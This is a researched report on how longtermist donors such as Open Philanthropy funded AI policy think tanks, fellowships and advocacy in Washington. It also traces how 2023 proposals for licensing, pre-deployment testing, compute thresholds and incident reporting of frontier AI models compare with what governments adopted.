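# Frontier AI oversight proposals from longtermist-funded organizations, and what governments adopted

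## Longtermist donors and five ways to oversee frontier AI

A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose AI model that could endanger public safety, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Before 2023, almost no government had rules aimed at such models. Since then, the European Union and some American states have passed laws, and Britain and the United States have set up public bodies that test the models. Many of the ideas in those measures had appeared earlier in papers from research and advocacy organizations that got much of their money from donors worried about the long-term future. This overlap has made the donors a subject of political debate, but it does not show whether their money produced the rules, which is harder to establish.

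### From the long-term future to AI

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its strong version, the chief one. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley argue that the number of people who could still live is enormous even on conservative estimates, and that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens. If so, extinction would mean the loss of all those future lives as well as the lives of everyone now on Earth. Suppose, for illustration, that ten trillion people will live if humanity survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand would then be worth a billion lives in expectation, far more than any hospital programme could save. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill define the strong version more precisely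 as the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

None of this is specific to AI, since pandemics and nuclear war could also end humanity. The effects of most actions today fade within a few generations, but AI may be an exception. A superintelligent system would probably be influential and long-lasting, so by the reasoning in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that paper, the effects of efforts to shape its development are unlikely to fade.

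Critics tend to accept the premise about future people but reject multiplying probabilities by the size of the future. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp point out that these probabilities come from polling experts about something unprecedented, so they are based on opinion rather than on observed frequencies, as the odds of a coin toss are. They argue that when such an opinion is multiplied by a large enough future, the result outweighs anything that matters to people now alive, including their rights.

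### The donors

Many of the donors came to these ideas through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when MacAskill and fellow Oxford philosopher Toby Ord started a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities.

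The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it had helped them give away more than $4 billion by then. Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe the organization as the main grantmaker in the field.

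In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy would make AI a priority in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, at 10 percent or more within 20 years. He argued that misuse or an accident could then do harm on a global scale, and that few people were working on the problem. He knew of no private funder of similar size apart from Elon Musk, whose attention had moved to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Karnofsky's biggest reservation was whether anyone could do useful work so early. He also worried that publicity about the risks might lead to premature or counterproductive regulation, though Open Philanthropy went on to support a lot of AI policy work. A catastrophe within his 20-year window would harm people alive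 in 2016, whatever it did to their descendants.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of recommenders advises on each round of grants. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn founded with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and others, both makes grants and campaigns. Campos and Schiff report that Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for an early round of its research grants. In 2023 the institute published the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, and the fund ended that November when the exchange went bankrupt.

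A longtermist-funded organization is one that takes substantial money from donors who cite the long-term future or existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). The label describes an organization's funding and is not reliable evidence of what its staff believe. Even a grant from Open Philanthropy is weak evidence of motive, because it has also funded malaria vaccine trials, campaigns to build more housing, and better conditions on farms. Campos and Schiff find that groups working on AI risk disagree on the most basic matters. Some think that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make the world safer because they care more about risk than their rivals do. Others think the same companies have done the most to speed up the danger, and they want a halt to advanced development. A donor who funds both camps is therefore supporting conflicting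 policies.

### The five tools

The proposals that these organizations put to governments came in many versions, but five tools recur, and each has an older relative outside AI.

*Licensing* means that a developer needs government permission before training or releasing a model, just as a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined the trials and approved it. Licensing is the most restrictive of the five approaches because the product stays off the market if the regulator does nothing.

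A *compute threshold* determines which models a rule covers by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Legal duties begin above the threshold. Road law in the United States uses weight in a similar way, generally requiring a commercial licence to drive a truck heavier than 26,000 pounds. Weight is a crude guide to danger, but anyone with a scale can check it before an accident happens.

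*Pre-deployment evaluation* means testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its release, much as a carmaker crash-tests a new design before selling it. AI evaluation is less mature than crash testing, because evaluators are still working out what to look for. A model may also have an ability that no test brought out.

*Incident reporting* is a duty to tell an authority about harms or near misses involving an AI system. The usual comparison is aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers report near-collisions as well as crashes so that investigators can find a fault before it kills anyone.

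A *safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, usually without the power to block a release. The US National Transportation Safety Board is similarly limited. It investigates accidents and recommends changes, but other agencies decide whether to require them.

Legislators can adopt the tools together or separately. A compute threshold might determine who needs a licence, or only who has to file a report. A government can also set up an institute without imposing any duty on companies.

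### The case from people now alive

A government that took the ten-trillion calculation literally would soon anger its voters. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023), builds an argument on that problem. Both men are insiders, since Thornley co-authored the case for strong longtermism described above and their paper's 2024 working-paper version lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

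They object that the best-known longtermist argument demands too much. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, then even a tiny reduction in that risk justifies almost any sacrifice by people alive today. Governments would build self-sustaining colonies in remote places, pay researchers large salaries to avoid slightly risky technologies, and cut Social Security and medical care to fund these measures. No democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it.

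Shulman and Thornley instead use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for safety rules. Officials estimate how much citizens would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, and use that to calculate a value for each life saved.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's published estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, their combined risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 percent over the century and 1.85 percent per decade. With a world population below 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

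They list measures against all three dangers, project a cost of less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume the whole package would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The benefit therefore exceeds the cost even if people born later are given no weight.

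These assumptions are deliberately harsh. Under those the paper considers more reasonable (half a percentage point of risk, $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost.

The assumed fall in risk is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a great many worlds like this one and to agree that the measures would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and Müller and Spielkamp's complaint about polled opinions applies to those estimates too. The margin is also thin on the harsh assumptions. If some parts of the package do less good per dollar, the weakest could fail the test even though the average passes. The result also depends on the United States being large and rich. A country with a fifth of the people and a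 fifth of the official value per life, which is roughly Britain's position, gets one twenty-fifth of the benefit, about $26 billion. Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share the cost, but that requires an agreement that may not be reached.

A further gap, more important for AI oversight, is that the calculation leaves out the burden of licensing. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemize before rounding up, AI accounts for at most $10 billion, which goes to research on safety and governance. The burden of licensing falls mostly on developers and on people who wait longer for useful products. The argument therefore makes a decent case for public spending on AI safety, but it does not show that any of the stricter tools would pass the same cost-benefit test.

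On the department's main figure, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a little over $2 trillion to Americans, before discounting. A government that follows cost-benefit analysis would therefore buy the cheap protection and stop when a further cut of that size costs more. Shulman and Thornley concede that a strong longtermist would keep paying. They also concede that a longtermist would shift money from nuclear risk towards AI and pandemics, and would pay for refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization.

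They reply that the extra spending would achieve little, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and each measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10 percent chance that an escape ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving one chance lowers the total by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how steeply the returns fall in practice. One contributor to a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* judged that existential risk is a contender for top priority even if only the present generation counts, but that making it the clear priority takes at least moderate weight on longtermism.

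Economic models with ordinary discounting can still justify large sacrifices. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses a 3 percent discount rate, a benevolent planner would give up at least 10 percent of all consumption every year to avoid the danger from AI, even with the risk parameters at 1 percent. However, the planner has an infinite horizon, so the result does not rest on living people alone. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), dispute that reducing extinction risk stands out from other good causes in standard population models.

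Shulman and Thornley say that longtermists may try to persuade their fellow citizens to care more about the far future, and that governments should then spend what citizens are willing to pay for it. Five dollars a year from each American would come to $1.65 billion, enough for extensive refuges. They say longtermists should not press governments, in public or in private, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

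A longtermist who accepts this can argue for AI safety measures without mentioning the far future. They can do so honestly because the reasons about living people are real and, where the calculations support them, sufficient. The funders' own vocabulary has moved in a similar direction. In May 2023 Alexander Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, still wrote of Open Philanthropy's "Longtermism portfolio". In its November 2025 announcement, Coefficient Giving explained its AI work as a remedy for a market failure in which competing companies reap the rewards of faster progress and leave much of the risk to others. As a result, the wording of a public safety bill doesn't show whether longtermists are behind it.

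### Telling influence from resemblance

Uptake, the appearance of a proposal in an official measure, is fairly easy to establish. Cause is not. Three questions help.

A general resemblance between a proposal and the official text is weak evidence that the proposal influenced it, because many people have suggested testing dangerous products before sale. An unusual number or definition that appears in both is much stronger evidence.

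A citation, a consultation response, or a drafter's own account of where a clause came from would be enough to document a route from a proposal to an adopted rule. A former grantee in the drafter's office is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the proposal could have arrived that way.

The idea could have come from elsewhere. Officials knew about drug approval and aviation reports long before anyone paid for research on frontier AI, and companies and academics had their own proposals.

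The last question is the hardest, and effective altruists have long asked it about their own grants. Campos and Schiff describe the dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics within the movement say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders answer that without it OpenAI would have raised funds from others, or slightly earlier than it did, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over OpenAI's approach to safety. No one can observe what would have happened without the grant to check who is right.

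An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's AI forums. Müller and Spielkamp see this as a direct channel of institutional influence. The placement is documented and is good evidence of access. The evidence that the funder changed a policy is incomplete, because Müller and Spielkamp identify no passage in an official text that matches a funded proposal and do not ask whether Heinrich, or another adviser, would have taken the same positions without Katz.

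## Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants in Washington, 2019 to 2024

Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* paid fifteen fellows, including Max Katz, to work on AI or biosecurity policy. By the time it began, Open Philanthropy had been building expertise in Washington for three years and had committed about $100 million to one think tank at Georgetown University. It also funded research at older institutions, classes for congressional staff, and a safety group that later hired a lobbyist. The grant pages of Open Philanthropy and of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, list most of these payments and sometimes the reasons for them.

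Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking drew partly on efforts to secure nuclear weapons. *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran these grants, begins with the break-up of the Soviet Union, which had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and the Nunn-Lugar Act, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle many of them. Muehlhauser concedes that relatively few people in AI governance shared the funder's focus on "transformative" AI, since the subject was speculative and further ahead than most people plan. With few such people to fund, Open Philanthropy both supported experts who cared about AI for other reasons and brought new people into the field.

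### A security think tank at Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies what new technologies mean for national and international security. Open Philanthropy predicted in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that rapid progress in AI would bring more frequent demands for government action. Because the effects of that action would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019, the funder wanted officials to have good advisers when those demands came.

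It also thought that many people in defence and foreign policy confused security with technological superiority. A lead over rivals does not prevent accidents, and a race to get one may cause them. A lead also does not prevent what Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, called "emergent effects", which appear only in a system as a whole, such as an arms race or a crisis in which each side feels it must strike first or lose its weapons. Danzig had made this case in *Technology Roulette*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy had already paid for him to promote such ideas through a 2018 grant of about $400,000, described in its *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*.

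Open Philanthropy worried that heavy government involvement in AI, "and especially regulation", could be premature and harmful, and that CSET might bring this about by drawing attention to the subject. Karnofsky had expressed much the same fear in 2016. Open Philanthropy still made the grant, its largest in this field, because it believed that CSET shared its caution, so the grant was not an attempt to bring about new rules.

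Open Philanthropy's support depended heavily on the director, Jason Matheny, and it wrote that it would have to reconsider that support if he left. Matheny had worked in global health for years and co-founded New Harvest, a non-profit that supports research on meat grown from cells. He then ran IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy thought he shared its interest in doing good cost-effectively, and defence and intelligence leaders told it that he was credible. Matheny left for the Biden White House, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security, and later became head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has long advised the US military.

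Open Philanthropy continued to fund CSET under its next director, Dewey Murdick, adding $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. CSET announced a $42 million increase, which doesn't match the August figure, but either amount brings the total above $100 million. By comparison, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave CSET $5 million for work on AI and cybersecurity. Murdick told The Hoya, a student newspaper, that the first grant had been a risk and the new one was "validation" (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). By then the center had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports.

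### Grants to other organizations

CNAS at first received small grants for particular projects. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes a grant of about $101,000 to bring together American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for ways to stop military AI from causing a war by miscalculation. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* records a grant of a similar size in October 2020 for work by CNAS researcher Paul Scharre. In July 2022 Open Philanthropy committed $5.1 million over three years, more than forty times the Scharre grant. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* gives the purpose only as AI policy and governance.

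The Wilson Center, a non-partisan policy forum, ran AI seminars and then a training program for congressional staff. In Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)*, the funder said it hoped the seminars would "identify and empower influential experts", which it called a key part of its AI policy strategy. It then funded a pilot of the training program, which Good Ventures lists at $291,214. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* lists a further $2 million over two years.

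The Center for AI Safety was a different kind of grantee because it spoke openly about human extinction. Its first large grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, funded technical research and field-building, which means recruiting and training people to work on a problem. Another grant, described in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, funded philosophers and competitions at a machine-learning conference. By April 2023, Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* included "advocacy" in its description of the center's work. In May, the center organized a public letter on the "risk of extinction from AI", signed by figures at the leading AI companies.

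In October 2023, Open Philanthropy made a last payment to the Center for AI Safety, an "exit grant" that Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes as about a year of operating support. The same month, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that the center had registered its first federal lobbyist. Neither source links the two events.

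The gifts to RAND came after Matheny joined, and he had discretion over how to spend them. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* praises his record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. Matheny put the first gift, $5.5 million in April 2023, into a technology policy training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes a second gift in October 2023, part of which went to RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies. Three more came in 2024. The smallest, described in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, went to the same training program and research fund as the first. Open Philanthropy lists another at $5 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* covers the largest. A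 smaller gift followed in 2025.

RAND also received a biosecurity grant in May 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Biosecurity Policy* puts it at $16.5 million, Open Philanthropy at one point listed it at $14 million, and press reports in 2023 put it at $10 million. The grant supports work against pandemics as well as weapons, so adding it to the AI grants would overstate spending on AI by more than half.

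The main grants up to the end of 2024 were:

| Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Jan 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launch a think tank on security and emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | Jan 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| CSET | Aug 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | Oct 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security | Open Philanthropy |
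| CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures |
| Wilson Center | June 2020 | $496,540 | AI policy seminars | Good Ventures |
| Wilson Center | Apr 2021 | $291,214 | Pilot of an AI policy training program | Good Ventures |
| Wilson Center | Jan 2022 | $2,011,251 | AI training for congressional staff and other policymakers | Good Ventures |
| Center for AI Safety | Nov 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
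| Center for AI Safety | Feb 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and prizes | Good Ventures |
| Center for AI Safety | Apr 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support | Good Ventures |
| Center for AI Safety | Oct 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant | Good Ventures |
| RAND | Apr 2023 | $5,500,000 | Policy training program and research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | Oct 2023 | $10,500,000 | Training, graduate school, China center, research fund | Open Philanthropy |
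| RAND | Apr 2024 | $2,500,000 | Policy training program and research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | 2024 | $5,000,000 | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | Aug 2024 | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
| *AI and biosecurity together:* first fellowship cohort | Jan 2022 | $2,869,940 | Training and full-time policy placements | Good Ventures |
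| *Biosecurity, not AI:* RAND | May 2023 | $16,500,000 | Biosecurity research and training | Good Ventures |

Excluding the last two rows, the table totals about $152 million. Two-thirds of that went to CSET, and Open Philanthropy had awarded all of CSET's share by August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT made AI a pressing subject in Congress. Most of the money therefore paid for expertise in advance and cannot have been meant for any of the 2023 bills. Matsakis put the funder's total spending against harms from future AI at more than $330 million by October 2023, so most of that spending went elsewhere.

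### The Horizon fellowship

The fellowship began because Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist on the team that launched CSET, kept meeting engineers who knew AI well but had never worked in policy. Zwetsloot explains in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it was safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI, and that there were few programs where he could send the engineers to learn policy. Open Philanthropy had already given about $594,000 in March 2020 for scholarships to people exploring careers in AI policy, according to its *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support*. Zwetsloot had no legal entity to receive donations, so Open Philanthropy agreed to house the new fellowship on a trial basis.

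Open Philanthropy took applications for its technology policy fellowship until September 2021. Successful applicants did eight weeks of part-time training, at about seven hours a week plus a weekend in Washington, in which they practised policy writing and learned how the relevant offices work. They then had two months to find a host. The program introduced them to hiring managers and coached them for interviews, but the host decided whether to take them, and anyone without an offer had to drop out. People bound for Congress instead had three weeks of full-time training and three weeks to find an office. Placements lasted six or twelve months and could be renewed. *Technology Policy Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's call for applicants the following year, reports that all 15 finalists in the first cohort found a placement.

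The first cohort cost nearly $3 million, or about $191,000 a person, including running costs and grants to some of the hosts. Ten of its fifteen members went to think tanks and other non-profits, among them the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and CSET. Three joined the executive branch, at the Pentagon's policy office, the health department and the federal cybersecurity agency. Only Katz and Julia Pan, who joined a Senate Commerce subcommittee, went to Congress.

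The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 makes this kind of arrangement possible by letting non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies (Politico, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023). The office gets a full-time specialist at the donor's expense. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), among others, had been placing technical fellows in Congress for years. In 2019, about 100 offices were interested in the AAAS's 30 congressional fellows.

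After the trial, Zwetsloot set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service as a separate non-profit, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy. By October 2023, Politico had found current and former Horizon fellows at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the staff of two congressional committees, and in the offices of four senators. Three of the senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, were working on AI legislation with the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. The fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had proposed licences for advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

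It is harder to establish what these fellows did, and the available accounts do not identify any clause that a fellow wrote. In its calls for applicants, Open Philanthropy had told congressional fellows to expect to help draft legislation. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said its fellow specialized in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. A fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories and research, and the committee later hired the fellow full-time.

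Horizon says it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, does not steer fellows to particular offices, and takes no policy positions. Yet in a Google document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". Open Philanthropy added that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. By October 2023 this wording was no longer on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

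The two statements are compatible, because a person can be interested in catastrophic risk and conclude that it is small. But an invitation worded like that will draw more applicants who take the danger seriously than a neutral one would, even if nobody asks about their beliefs. The public calls of 2021 and 2022 had the same slant, since they were aimed at people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology.

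Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon works independently of its donors and refuses gifts from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. He did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings do not establish that share for later years. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles the filings, shows that the two largest visible gifts of 2024 total $10.9 million. They came through the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which pass on money for donors whom the filings do not name.

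The program has since grown considerably. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts more than 50 placements and reports that every fellow who had finished was still working in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors and relied partly on interviews with fellows, but a full record of placements is easy enough to check. Horizon says salaries now range from $78,000 to more than $190,000, and it lists the White House and the Department of War among its past hosts.

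### Research, training and lobbying

Among the grantees, CSET, CNAS and RAND mainly produced research, while Horizon and the Wilson Center's program trained people. RAND also used part of its gifts for training. CSET in effect trained people too, since by 2021 its former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress.

Open lobbying was rarer, and the Center for AI Safety is the clearest case among the larger grantees. Open Philanthropy also supported "policy research and advocacy" on AI safety at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The final payment, recorded in *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant*, was $423,500.

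CNAS told Politico that it takes no institutional positions on policy, and CSET said it had complete discretion over its recommendations. Individual researchers can still take sides. Scharre later argued for licensing advanced AI. At RAND, Jeff Alstott sent a licensing proposal to contacts in April 2023, telling them it was "not a RAND report" and that about 40 congressional staffers had already seen it. RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. That may well be true, but a funder doesn't need to influence researchers' conclusions if it chooses researchers whose interests match its own.

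Several groups with similar aims did not depend on Open Philanthropy. Matsakis describes Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose co-founder Eric Gastfriend said he was paying for it himself, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had closer ties to Open Philanthropy, which had given its parent, Rethink Priorities, $2.7 million for work on AI governance. A senator's meeting with one of these groups in 2023 could therefore be a sign of the wider effective altruism movement's influence but not of Moskovitz's funding.

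### China, chips and talent

The grant pages don't count reports by subject, so the best evidence of what the grantees studied is whom they hired and which programs they started. China was a prominent subject from the beginning. CSET's first stated goal was to assess technology abroad, particularly in "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities". Its lead analyst, William Hannas, had been the chief China science and technology analyst at a CIA unit, and its director of strategy, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied the AI industry in Beijing. RAND started its new China center with the October 2023 gift. Open Philanthropy also gave the Carnegie Endowment about $598,000 for research on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan.

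Talent was also an early theme. Zwetsloot's team at CSET studied how the United States could get the scientists and engineers it needed "to lead in AI", and the fellowship followed from that work. There is less on record about chips, though Matsakis found that some of the new groups wanted tighter limits on semiconductor exports to China. Much of the output covered other subjects. CSET wrote on robotics patents and on AI that learns from small amounts of data, and Horizon fellows worked on testing AI tools for fairness and on technology infrastructure in Africa.

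National security work was useful to both Open Philanthropy and government officials, and neither had to accept the other's reasons for supporting it. A report on who can make advanced chips helps an official who wants to stay ahead of China and a donor who wants to know which countries could build dangerous AI. Few specialists shared Open Philanthropy's concerns at the time, but it could hire people whom defence and intelligence officials already trusted. People in national security were also already familiar with the kinds of accidents and arms races that Open Philanthropy feared.

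This choice of language was risky because an audience that thinks in terms of rivalry may read a report on Chinese AI as a reason to race. Open Philanthropy itself had warned in 2019 that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make AI more dangerous. The grant pages do not show how officials interpreted such reports. By 2023 some grantees were also speaking directly about existential risk. Alstott did so before a Senate subcommittee that September, emphasizing biological weapons, and Senator Mitt Romney replied that the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

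### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy had links to the AI industry before it began its Washington program. In March 2017 it awarded OpenAI a $30 million grant. Under the terms set out in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), its then executive director, Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. According to Good Ventures, he and one other board member were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. The grant came with no shares in OpenAI. A year earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. In 2023 Adam D'Angelo was a director of both Asana and OpenAI.

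The ties to Anthropic are closer. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021 and has pledged to put any returns into philanthropy. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Muehlhauser, who had recommended the RAND gifts and handled the first CSET grant, was one of Anthropic's four board members in October 2023. Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company. Matheny had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust that September, a month before the $10.5 million gift to RAND. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Critics saw a conflict of interest in these relationships, but Open Philanthropy rejected the charge.

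Karnofsky later left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment to study early warning signs of dangerous AI capabilities. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that he was leaving because he was no longer much involved in Open Philanthropy's grantmaking.

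## Licensing, testing and incident reporting in the proposals of 2023

Longtermist funders had made grants for research and training for years before specific proposals appeared in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Over the next six months, an official at Open Philanthropy, researchers at organizations it supported, and the Future of Life Institute wrote plans for regulating frontier models. Most included a licence or something close to one, tests before release, and some form of incident reporting. The plans differed on how soon a government should require a licence and which danger would justify it.

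### The pause letter and its policy paper

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, to include every key developer, and to be imposed by governments if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute lists 31,810 signatures.

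The signatories were concerned about propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilization. Their footnotes cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines more intelligent than humans, and a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models.

Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) set out the details in seven recommendations: outside audits, limits on access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against leaks, more public money for safety research, and standards for identifying AI-generated content.

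The audit proposal comes close to licensing, because a developer could not release a model until accredited outside auditors had tested it for risks such as its use in weapons and issued a certificate. The staff took the idea from the "conformity assessments" in the draft EU AI Act. They also wanted developers to complete a risk assessment before training, as a condition of access to large amounts of computing power. Governments would monitor data centres, cloud companies would check who their customers were, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorized training runs.

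The institute took its design for the national agencies from a 2021 blueprint by Anton Korinek, an economist at the Brookings Institution who would soon co-author the most prominent paper on regulating frontier AI. The institute added that agencies should require records of AI safety incidents. Its example, a facial recognition system that causes an innocent person's arrest, has little to do with frontier models or extinction.

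### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

In April Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser published a list of his own. Muehlhauser, in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (2023), suggested that the United States should:

1. control exports of frontier models, and restrict some access to them over the internet;
2. require security features on advanced chips, which could verify that users follow the rules or even shut the chips down remotely;
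3. track advanced chips, and license large clusters of them;
4. track frontier models, and license their development;
5. require strict protection of those models against theft;
6. require safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor;
7. fund particular kinds of research on controlling, understanding and testing models;
8. fund research on defensive information security;
9. create a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies can work together on safety and security;
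10. require reports of certain AI incidents;
11. clarify developers' liability for concrete harms;
12. create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly.

He supported both kinds of licence mainly because officials would otherwise not know what developers were doing. A company could escape the other rules by training a model on undeclared chips, and a regulator can hardly enforce security rules on a model it doesn't know about.

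He envisioned incident reports like those that aviation and data-breach rules already require. A regulator would collect reports of harms and close calls, keep many of them confidential, and use them to identify dangers and adapt its rules.

Muehlhauser said the opinions in the post were his own, not those of Open Philanthropy or of Anthropic, where he sat on the board. He added that none of the ideas was original to him, that none had had enough scrutiny or was ready to enact, and that any of them might do more harm than good. He wrote that the post "isn't intended to (and shouldn't) convince anyone".

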